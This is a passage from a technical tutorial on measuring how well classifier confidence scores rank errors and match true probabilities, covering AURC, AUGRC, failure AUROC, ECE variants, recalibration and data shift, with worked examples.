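Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong answers in the example form 21 pairs. Three right answers rank above the error at rank 4, six above the error at rank 8, and all seven above the error at rank 10. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, so the failure AUROC is 0.76. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

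Failure AUROC doesn't depend directly on how many answers are wrong, so it is useful for studying confidence separately from accuracy. Galil and colleagues therefore use it to compare 523 ImageNet classifiers of very different accuracy. In their share-price example, model B scores 1, and model A scores 0.5 because all of its confidences are tied. A good failure AUROC doesn't show that a classifier is fit for use, since one that is wrong on 60% of cases can still have a perfect score.

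### AUGRC and the identity behind it

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions instead of the number accepted. The result, shown in the last column of the table above, is the chance that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the average of this value over all coverages. The ten values in the table sum to 1.1, so the AUGRC is 0.11.

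AUGRC has a simple relationship to accuracy and failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues derive it with integrals, but counting pairs gives the same result. Draw a prediction $X$ at random from a large test set, then draw another, $Z$, and use its confidence as the threshold. This makes every coverage equally likely, so the AUGRC is the chance that $X$ is wrong and ranks above $Z$. There are two ways this can happen:

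- $X$ is wrong and $Z$ is right with probability $a(1-a)$. In that case, $X$ ranks above $Z$ with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$.
- Both are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$. In that case, $X$ ranks above $Z$ half the time.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

With $a = 0.7$ and an AUROC of 16/21, the formula gives $0.21 \times 5/21 + 0.09/2 = 0.095$, which is 0.015 less than the 0.11 from the table. The difference comes from drawing the same prediction twice. There are 100 ways to draw $X$ and $Z$ from ten predictions, and in three of them both are the same wrong prediction. These three draws count in full in the table, because the prediction at the threshold is accepted, but only as half in the formula, a difference of 1.5 draws out of 100.

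*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives the size of this gap as the error rate divided by $2n$ for $n$ predictions. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from zero, removes the gap and gives 0.095 directly. At 10,000 predictions and a 30% error rate, the gap is only 0.000015, but Kuboyama warns that it can still change a comparison, so an evaluator should use one version throughout.

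The identity implies that AUGRC always improves when accuracy or failure AUROC improves and the other stays the same. At 70% accuracy, AUGRC ranges from 0.045 for a perfect ranking to 0.15 for a random one. AUGRC adds nothing to failure AUROC for comparing confidence scores on the same classifier, because accuracy is then fixed and both metrics put the scores in the same order.

AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking in one number, but how much each should count depends on the user. In a large sample, the share-price models have AUGRCs of 0.025 for A and 0.18 for B, so A again scores better. Choosing A is reasonable for a user who needs an answer for most shares, but wrong for an investor who is happy to skip 60% of them.

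### The argument over AURC

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argued against using failure AUROC alone. Many ways of producing a confidence also change the classifier, so each method has its own set of errors to detect. A method that makes the classifier less accurate can even get a better failure AUROC if the extra errors are easy to spot. Their example is ConfidNet, which learns to predict a classifier's errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better failure AUROC than the softmax confidence averaged over Monte Carlo dropout passes. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had a better AURC than ConfidNet on both datasets, with 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100 and a very small difference on CIFAR-10.

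Jaeger and colleagues also objected to testing whether a score can tell which dataset an image came from, a common practice in research on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier of apes and bears correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from its training data. A score that flags the image gets credit, although there was no error to catch. They recommended testing scores against the classifier's actual errors, with AURC as the main summary because it combines accuracy and ranking without requiring a choice of weights. By that measure, no method they took from the literature beat ordinary softmax confidence across a realistic range of datasets and shifts.

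Two years later, Traub and colleagues, a group that includes Jaeger, rejected AURC. They accept that selective risk is the right figure for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. A developer who compares methods across all thresholds, however, doesn't yet know which predictions the system will accept, and should count errors among all of them. Averaging selective risks instead gives too much weight to a few confident errors. As a result, AURC can improve when both accuracy and failure AUROC get worse. Ten predictions are enough to show this:

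| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 (the example) | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.11 |
| 3, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.174 | 0.11 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.134 | 0.11 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.13 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.19 |

The top three rows have the same accuracy and failure AUROC but different AURCs. The last row has worse accuracy and failure AUROC than the row above it, but a better AURC. This is because the top-ranked prediction in the row above is wrong.

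Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. Under each measure, the order of the scores was stable when they resampled the test data, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of its predictions, because a handful of the other method's 446 errors were made with high confidence. The images behind such errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, which suggests that AURC amplifies label noise.

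The point about label noise seems to me the strongest part of the case.

It matters for any evaluator who has one recorded label per input. The argument from monotonicity is weaker, because it assumes that failure AUROC defines ranking quality. A hospital that plans to accept only the most confident 10% of predictions would care a great deal if the most confident one were wrong. But AUGRC gives low coverages little weight, because a system that accepts few predictions can accept only a few errors. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the curve when some coverages are irrelevant.

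Papers from 2026 use different measures. Kuboyama uses AUGRC, while Luo and colleagues train language models to improve AURC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) reports both. On both measures, softmax confidence and the variance between ensemble members ranked errors better than mutual information, the disagreement score used in the paper's referral policy. However, no score was best on every outcome of the policy.

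Several papers now report results at specific operating points alongside an area metric. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) adds the selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage to AURC, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, adds the coverage available at a target error rate. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, uses failure AUROC together with accuracy at given coverages.

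### Ties and other details that change the number

Suppose the predictions at ranks 3, 4 and 5 in the example have the same confidence. A sorting routine will order them arbitrarily, and the AURC is 0.187 if the error comes first among them but 0.128 if it comes last. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) avoids this by using the expected selective risk under a random order within each tied group, which gives 0.156 here. Failure AUROC conventionally counts a tied pair as half, and Kuboyama averages AUGRC over all orders within a tie. Both metrics keep their original values in this case.

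Ties are common in practice because computers round. With two labels and standard 32-bit numbers, a gap of more than about 17 between the logits gives a softmax confidence of exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding affected about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images for a vision transformer. Recomputing the softmax with 64-bit numbers raised its failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 and cut its AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095, without changing the model. They recommend either using 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax. Without either fix, rounding alone may make a new score appear better than softmax confidence.

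The area also depends on how it is computed. Averaging the ten selective risks gives 0.153. The area under straight lines joining the points from 10% to 100% coverage is 0.138, or 0.154 after dividing by the width of that range, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does. According to the same paper, pooling predictions from several trained models before sorting can give a quite different area from averaging the models' separate areas, because their confidences may not be on the same scale.

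Some papers also stop the curve before full coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result on language models. The original work didn't document its coverage range, so the reproduction computed the area both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. For one combination of model and test set, the original finding held only on the shortened curve.

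### Risk at a fixed coverage

A hospital whose pathologists can review 20% of its patches needs the selective risk at 80% coverage, which is 25% in the example. If it must keep errors below 15%, it needs the largest coverage that does so, which is 70%. Choosing a classifier by area can give the wrong one for either purpose. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and a better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But the transformer is more than 95% accurate at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet never reaches 95% at any coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem for methods that do well at 50% to 70% coverage and poorly at 80%.

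A classifier's accuracy can put a target out of reach, so it helps to check the target before comparing confidence scores. A classifier with accuracy $a$ can't exceed a selective accuracy of $a/c$ at coverage $c$, because there aren't enough right answers to accept. In the example, the limit at 80% coverage is 87.5%. Jiang and colleagues apply this to eight small language models whose first diagnosis was right for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases. Even with a perfect ranking, none of the models could be more than 46% accurate on the 10% of cases it was most confident about, and exceeding that limit at the same coverage would require more correct diagnoses.

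A deployed system usually has a fixed confidence threshold, but its coverage, the fraction of cases it accepts, can change on new data. A risk measured at 80% coverage therefore describes the system only while the threshold still accepts about 80% of cases.

### How precise the estimates are

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, and at low coverage there may be few accepted predictions and even fewer errors. If a classifier makes 5 errors in 500 accepted cases, the observed risk is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. A second classifier with 10 errors in 500 might be no worse. Even zero errors in 500 are consistent with a true rate of 0.7%. With 20 errors in 2,000 cases, the observed risk is still 1%, but the interval narrows to 0.6% to 1.5%. Precision depends on the number of accepted cases, so a test set of 10,000 examples provides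 only 500 cases for estimating the risk at 5% coverage.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent and that the evaluator chose the threshold without looking at the labels. Evaluators who try many thresholds and keep the best tend to pick a lucky one. Gogulapati corrects for this by setting aside labelled images for choosing thresholds and making the error bounds strict enough to hold for all 315 candidate rules at once. With 250 such images, a rule has to accept at least 171 without error to certify a risk below 5%. For two of the five confidence scores he tested, no threshold could be certified at that level. With 1,000 images, a score based on softmax entropy was certified at 5% and accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted images were wrong. The study used one network, one training run and undistorted images, and its guarantee doesn't extend to shifted data.

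Evaluators can use the bootstrap to estimate the sampling error of AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC. They draw a test set of the same size with replacement from the original, recompute the metric, and repeat this a few hundred times. To compare two confidence scores, they should evaluate both on the same resampled sets and compute an interval for the difference.

Comparing rankings also takes more labels than comparing accuracies. When two classifiers give the same answer to an example, its label can't affect which one is more accurate. It can still affect which has the lower AUGRC, because the classifiers may rank the example differently. In 108 comparisons across nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labels for the examples where the classifiers disagreed were always enough to determine which was more accurate, but never which had the lower AUGRC. Determining the lower AUGRC took at least 56%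 to 57% of all labels on average, even when the labels were chosen with hindsight.

### Which summary to report

| Decision | Summary | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a system that must handle a given share of cases | Selective risk at that coverage, with its interval | 25% at 80% coverage (3% to 65%) |
| Deploy a system under a maximum error rate | Largest coverage that stays within it | 70% for a maximum of 15% |
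| Choose a confidence score for a fixed classifier, with no coverage in mind | Failure AUROC | 0.76 |
| Choose between systems with different accuracy, with no coverage in mind | AUGRC, with accuracy and failure AUROC alongside | 0.11 (70% and 0.76) |
| Compare with published AURC results | AURC, computed in the same way | 0.153 |

When the coverage is known only roughly, say between 70% and 90%, the average selective risk over that range is more useful than any area computed over the full curve. All of these summaries treat every error as equally bad, and *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one makes much more serious mistakes. If evaluators publish the confidence and outcome for every test example along with the curve, readers who weigh errors differently or need a different coverage can compute their own figure.

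## Scoring the probabilities with calibration

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. But the 5% threshold for a second reading works only if the stated probabilities are right, as well as their order.

### Calibration of the answer and of every label

A classifier's top prediction is calibrated if, for every confidence $c$ that it reports,

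$$\mathbb{P}(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists two stricter versions of calibration. Class-wise calibration applies the same condition to each label's probability. Among patches with a stated 20% chance of tumour, 20% should be tumours, whether or not "tumour" was the classifier's answer. Full calibration requires that, among examples given the same probabilities for all labels, each label's frequency matches its probability.

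Evaluators mostly check the calibration of the top prediction, which is all they can check when a classifier reports nothing else. This check can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a classifier labels 50 patches "tumour" and 50 "no tumour", always with 80% confidence, and is right on 35 of the "tumour" patches and 45 of the others. It is right on 80 of the 100 patches, so its top prediction is perfectly calibrated. But it gave the "tumour" patches an 80% chance of tumour when the rate was 70%, and the others a 20% chance when the rate was 10%. The stated chance of a tumour was ten percentage points too high for both groups. Evaluators should therefore test the probability that people will act on.

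Full calibration is much harder to check because, with ten labels and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible lists of probabilities, and most of them would never occur in a test set. Most of the theory below concerns a single yes-or-no outcome. It applies directly to the probability of a tumour, and also to the top prediction if the outcome is "the answer was right".

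### A hundred predictions

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence}) - \text{confidence}\,\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
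| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. The classifier is overconfident at the top two levels and underconfident at the lowest, but ECE does not distinguish between the two errors.

Suppose another classifier gives the same 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.78. Since 78 of the answers are right, its ECE is 0, but its failure AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.69 for the three-level classifier. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, make the general point that a predictor that always outputs the average rate is perfectly calibrated. The best possible predictor is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone can't be used to distinguish the two.

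### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. It is a proper score, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

The three-level classifier scores 0.1585 and the constant one 0.1716. A decomposition shows where the difference comes from. Let $n_b$ be the number of predictions at confidence $c_b$, $a_b$ their accuracy, and $a$ the overall accuracy:

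$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

| | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.0025 | 0.0156 | 0.1716 | 0.1585 |
| Always 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |

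Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and the constant classifier has none because it has only one level. The three-level classifier loses 0.0025 through miscalibration but gains 0.0156 by separating safer answers from riskier ones.

Lane describes base uncertainty in the decomposition as a property of the data, which is true when the outcome is the label itself, but it depends on the classifier when the outcome is whether the answer was right. A classifier of 1,000 species that is right 5% of the time and always reports 5% confidence has a Brier score of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, far better than either classifier above. The version of the score that covers every label's probability doesn't reward low accuracy in this way, so it is better for comparing classifiers of different accuracy.

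The decomposition also requires repeated confidences. If all confidences differ, every group contains one prediction, resolution equals base uncertainty, and the reliability term equals the whole score. Lane therefore considers the decomposition less useful for algorithms than for human forecasters, who like round numbers. Evaluators can still group similar confidences, but the result then depends on how they group them.

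### Estimating ECE with bins

The standard way to estimate expected calibration error (ECE) is to divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each. The estimate is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin, which also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there.

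Wide bins let errors cancel. If one bin contains both the 0.75 and the 0.55 predictions, its average confidence is 0.67 and its accuracy is 0.66, so the estimated ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.03.

The position of the bin edges can matter even more. Gopalan and Hu give an example in which half the cases are positive and a predictor states 50% for every case, so its ECE is 0. If it instead states 50.001% for the positive cases and 49.999% for the negative ones, its ECE jumps to almost 0.5, because the actual rates in those two groups are 100% and 0%. With ten equal bins, an edge at 50% separates the groups and the estimated ECE is almost 0.5. With eleven, both groups fall into the middle bin and the estimate is 0.

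Narrow bins, by contrast, make ECE too high. The accuracy in a bin varies by chance, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive score instead of 0. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this bias exactly for the squared version of ECE, using a calibrated predictor whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal bins and $n$ predictions, the bias is close to $K/(6n)$. For 1,000 predictions, that is 0.0017 with 10 bins and 0.017 with 100.

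The bias is large enough to explain the whole ECE of the three-level classifier. A perfectly calibrated classifier that made 50 predictions at 0.95, 30 at 0.75 and 20 at 0.55 would have an average estimated ECE of 0.049, so an observed 0.05 on 100 predictions is no evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 predictions in the same proportions, the average would be only about 0.005, and an observed 0.05 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. Because the bias shrinks as the test set grows, evaluators shouldn't compare ECEs from test sets of different sizes.

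An evaluator can find the chance level for any test set by simulation:

1. Keep the confidences and replace each outcome with a random one that is "right" with the stated probability.
2. Compute the ECE with the same bins.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and see where the real ECE falls among the results.

According to research that Lane reviews, bins that each contain the same number of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, though they can be very wide where confidences are sparse. One study used cross-validation to choose the number of bins and got 14 for 5,000 predictions, which is within the usual range of 10 to 20. This supports the usual range when errors vary smoothly, but not when they change direction within a bin.

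### Why no estimate of ECE is safe for every distribution

The erratic world from the discussion of single examples has a counterpart for calibration. Suppose a classifier's confidences are all close to 50% and no two in the test set are exactly equal. In one world, each answer is right with the stated probability, so the classifier is calibrated. In the other, a coin toss has fixed the outcome for each exact confidence value, so answers given with 50.0137% confidence might always be right and answers given with 50.0138% always wrong. The test set looks the same in both worlds. But the squared ECE is 0 in the calibrated world and about 0.25 in the other, where the accuracy at each exact confidence is 0 or 1. Any estimator gives the same average result in both worlds, so that average is off by at least 0.125 in at least one of them.

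Chatterjee and Barber adapt the general result from a 2024 theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues. If a predictor's outputs cover an interval around some value $c$, every estimator of its squared ECE has an average error of at least $c(1-c)/2$ for some distribution. A larger test set doesn't reduce this bound.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved a related limit on calibration guarantees. If a procedure takes $n$ labelled examples and returns a predictor with a guarantee of low ECE under every distribution, then when labels are noisy, that predictor must usually concentrate nearly all its outputs on at most about $n^2$ distinct values. A predictor with a continuous range of confidences therefore can't have such a guarantee, although one that rounds its confidences to 20 levels can.

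ECE estimates can still be useful. For any one predictor and distribution, some estimators approach the true ECE as the test set grows, but the theorems show that no test-set size is large enough for every distribution. The evaluator therefore has to assume that accuracy doesn't vary sharply between neighbouring confidences. This is usually plausible, but the test set cannot confirm it.

This limit matters because a low true ECE is useful for making decisions. Suppose a user acts when the stated probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and loses $\tau$ by acting needlessly or $1-\tau$ by failing to act when needed. Rossellini and colleagues show that reworking the stated probabilities could reduce this user's average loss by at most the ECE. They call a measure with such a guarantee actionable, and one that can be reliably estimated from data testable. ECE is actionable but not testable in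 general.

### Distance to calibration

One alternative is the distance to calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is the smallest average absolute difference between the probabilities of the predictor under test and those of any perfectly calibrated predictor for the same inputs.

ECE is also a distance, but it is always measured to the predictor that replaces each confidence with the accuracy at that confidence. Another calibrated predictor may be much closer. In the example with 50.001% and 49.999%, the predictor that always outputs 50% is calibrated, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.00001, while the ECE is almost 0.5.

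Evaluators cannot search through all calibrated predictors, so they compute the smooth calibration error instead. They subtract the confidence from each outcome, multiply the result by a weight that is a function of the confidence, and average the products. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any allowed function gives. The weights must lie between −1 and 1. They must also change no faster than the confidence, which makes the measure insensitive to tiny differences in confidence. The three-level classifier has a smooth calibration error of 0.032.

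Rossellini and colleagues count the distance to calibration as testable, with a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But Gopalan and Hu point out in their survey that two predictors can have identical confidences and outcomes but different distances, because the distance also depends on the inputs. No measure based only on confidences and outcomes can distinguish a distance of at least 0.1 from one of at most 0.02. The smooth calibration error estimates the smallest distance compatible with the data to within a factor of two, and the true distance may be larger.

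A small distance to calibration also doesn't protect a user with a sharp threshold. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which 75% of outcomes are positive, and a predictor states slightly less than 75% for every positive case and slightly more for every negative one. Its distance to calibration is negligible, yet a user with a threshold of exactly 75% makes the wrong decision every time. The example is contrived. Gopalan and Hu cite guarantees for users who respond gradually or add some randomness to their decisions, but these guarantees are weaker, since a smooth calibration error of $\varepsilon$ only limits the extra loss to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

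### Cutoff calibration error and cumulative differences

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure based on ranges of confidence, because most decisions depend on whether a probability is above or below some cutoff. To compute the cutoff calibration error:

1. Subtract the confidence from each outcome.
2. Choose an interval of confidences, add up the differences inside it, and divide by the total number of predictions.
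3. Repeat this for every possible interval and keep the largest absolute value.

In the example, 45 answers at a confidence of 0.95 are right, compared with the expected 47.5, which contributes −0.025. The 0.75 level contributes −0.015 and the 0.55 level +0.010. The interval containing the top two levels has the largest total in absolute value, so the cutoff calibration error, which can never exceed the ECE, is 0.04.

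Instead of checking the intervals one at a time, evaluators can sort the predictions by confidence and keep a running total of the differences. Each interval then corresponds to the change in the total between two points. In the example, the total goes from 0 to 0.010, then to −0.005 and −0.030, so its highest and lowest values again differ by 0.04.

Lane calls metrics based on such running totals cumulative metrics. They need no bins or smoothing. A plot of the total against the share of predictions included so far falls where the classifier is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. A summary can use the total's range, as above, or its largest distance from zero, which is 0.03 here. The largest distance is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. In a comparison Lane cites, it was one of only two metrics whose values stayed consistent across test sets of different sizes.

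For the cutoff calibration error, Rossellini and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the estimate is within about $22.4/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value with 95% probability. This bound is loose. It allows an error of 0.077 for the 85,054 patches of the Camelyon17 test, and it rules out no value for the 100 predictions. A bootstrap interval will usually be much narrower but doesn't have the same guarantee.

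Cutoff calibration error also gives a guarantee to a user who acts on a threshold. The average loss from acting on the stated probabilities is at most twice the cutoff calibration error above the loss from acting on any reworking that keeps their order. ECE also covers reworkings that change the order, but Rossellini and colleagues argue that this is an unrealistic standard. For example, nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their argument is convincing for a forecast that already ranks days well. But if a classifier's 90% answers are less accurate than its 70% answers, a good reworking should change the order, and the cutoff guarantee doesn't cover the loss from keeping it.

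### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates the squared ECE by comparing neighbours:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence.
2. Subtract each confidence from its outcome.
3. Multiply each difference by the next one in the list.
4. Add up the products and divide by the number of predictions.

Suppose two neighbours have almost the same confidence, and accuracy there is 0.05 below it. The outcome minus the confidence then averages −0.05 for each neighbour, and because the two outcomes are independent, the product of these differences averages $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. For a calibrated classifier the product averages 0. Squaring a single difference would also include the randomness of the outcome itself. Neighbours therefore serve the same purpose here as repeated inputs did for true label probabilities.

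The average value of rankECE is never negative and never exceeds the squared ECE. It falls short of the squared ECE by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation of the gap, meaning the sum of all its rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. The evaluator therefore still needs an assumption about $V$, but a mild one. Chatterjee and Barber give an example in which the gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2 in 25 cycles, so the squared ECE is 0.04. Averaging within ten bins cancels most of this and leaves at most 0.016, while rankECE with 10,000 predictions averages at least 0.0379.

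They also tested rankECE on four pretrained models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, repeated this 100 times, and compared the average estimates with a reference value from 50,000 reviews. On average, rankECE came closer to the reference than the binned estimates. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but not consistently for the other two, and one bin for every 20 reviews gave estimates that stayed too high. The reference was itself a binned estimate, corrected for bias, because the models' true ECE is unknown.

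Averages over 100 samples show little about how noisy a single estimate is, and an evaluator has only one test set. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions with confidences close to those of the three-level classifier, and its gaps are 0.05. Its squared ECE is 0.0025, but Chatterjee and Barber's formula suggests that chance alone moves rankECE by about 0.0015 either way, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss the miscalibration about half the time. Binned ECE with three well-placed bins would detect it easily, because it averages thousands of outcomes before squaring. Binning works better for broad, steady errors, and rankECE works better for errors that change direction within a bin. RankECE also doesn't require choosing the number of bins, which leaves less room for picking a flattering result.

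| Measure | Value for the 100 predictions | What data can establish for any distribution | What a small true value gives a user with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | Little, unless confidences repeat | Nearly the lowest cost that any reworking could achieve |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.032 | Its own value, and a rough range for the distance to calibration | Nothing if the threshold is sharp |
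| Cutoff calibration error | 0.04 | Its own value | Nearly the lowest cost among reworkings that keep the order |
| rankECE (squared scale) | −0.003 | Its own average, which is a lower bound on the squared ECE | The same as ECE, if the gap has few large swings |

(The rankECE figure is the average over random orders of the tied predictions. A single estimate can be negative by chance.)

### Recalibration

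Developers can correct miscalibrated confidences after training by fitting a map from old values to new ones on labelled examples held out from both training and the final test. The most common map for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidences and a $T$ below 1 raises them. With two labels and a logit gap of 4, for example, the confidence is 98% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=2$ and 73% at $T=4$. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the held-out labels the highest probability overall. Temperature scaling doesn't change which label has the largest logit, so the model's answers stay the same.

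Other maps work directly on a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, which is a staircase. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin.

Platt scaling fits a curve of fixed shape, so it can't correct every error. Rossellini and colleagues construct a predictor with four possible outputs that Platt scaling leaves miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They also prove that isotonic regression's cutoff calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under any distribution. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it needs few labels but has the same weakness as Platt scaling. These guarantees concern new data from the distribution that supplied the labels, and recalibration for shifted data needs separate treatment.

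### What recalibration does to the ranking

Applying a strictly increasing map to the confidence scores preserves the ranking of predictions, so the risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC are unchanged. Temperature scaling is such a map when there are two labels.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because the confidence depends on all the logits. Suppose one image has a single close rival label, with logit gaps of 1 and 10, and another has two moderate rivals, with gaps of 1.8 and 1.8. Their confidences are 73% and 75% at $T=1$, but 62% and 55% at $T=2$, so the image with the single rival now ranks higher. Whether such swaps help depends on the classifier.

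Staircase maps create ties. If histogram binning puts the 0.75 and 0.55 predictions in the same bin, both become 0.66. The classifier is then perfectly calibrated, but it can no longer accept the 70% accurate answers before the 60% accurate ones. The table compares this with other ways of assigning confidences to the same 100 answers, treating the observed accuracies as exact.

| Stated confidences | ECE | Brier score | Failure AUROC | Error rate at 80% coverage |
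|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.1585 | 0.69 | 17.5% |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0.1560 | 0.69 | 17.5% |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.2110 | 0.69 | 17.5% |
| 0.90, 0.66, 0.66 | 0 | 0.1572 | 0.67 | 19.0% |
| 0.78 throughout | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.50 | 22.0% |

Earlier research disagreed about whether recalibration helps selective classification. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling can improve it, while Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration may make abstention worse. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the disagreement to the type of map used to recalibrate the confidence scores. They bound the gap between a classifier's selective accuracy and that of a perfect ranking by a sum of terms for noisy labels, a classifier too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical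 problems such as distribution shift. The ranking term is the difference in average correctness probability between the predictions that the classifier accepts and an equally large set of the predictions most likely to be correct. An increasing map doesn't change which predictions the classifier accepts at a given coverage, so it can't reduce this term.

Their experiments on synthetic data and on image and language benchmarks were consistent with this. Temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Improving the ranking required new information, either from the network's internal features or from several models. For example, suppose one network in an ensemble is 90% confident on each of two patches. Averaging in four other networks leaves the confidence at 90% on one patch but lowers it to 60% on the other. No function of the first network's confidence could separate the patches,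 because it would give both the same value.

This difference in what developers can repair is a practical reason to compute both scores. The Brier score combines them, and it is better for the constant 0.78 than for the inflated confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. But a hospital that can review 20% of its patches would do better with the inflated confidences. A user with a cost threshold couldn't rely on them without recalibration. An increasing map fitted on enough labelled examples would lower their Brier score to about 0.156, while no map can improve the constant classifier.

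## Setting up the evaluation on shifted data

Developers choose temperatures and confidence thresholds using labelled examples. The calculations so far depend on those examples resembling the data the classifier is used on, and at a new hospital they may not. The evaluator then wants to know how well the classifier performs with the original settings, and how much better it could perform if someone labelled some of the new data and used it to choose new settings.

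### Three kinds of shift

Let $p(x)$ describe how common each input is and $p(y)$ how common each label is. Researchers name a shift after the part that changes.

| Shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Example at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | stays the same | More patches with dark, crowded cells |
| Label | usually changes | changes | usually changes | Fewer tumours, but they look the same as before |
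| Concept | may change | may change | changes | Pathologists mark fainter signs as tumour |

Under label shift, the appearance of each class, $p(x|y)$, stays the same, but the true label probabilities change because they depend on how common each class is. Camelyon17, for example, contains equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Suppose a patch has an 80% chance of being a tumour in this balanced set, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of a hospital's patches show tumour, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, and the probability falls to 31%. A classifier calibrated on the balanced patches would therefore overstate the chance of a tumour at that hospital.

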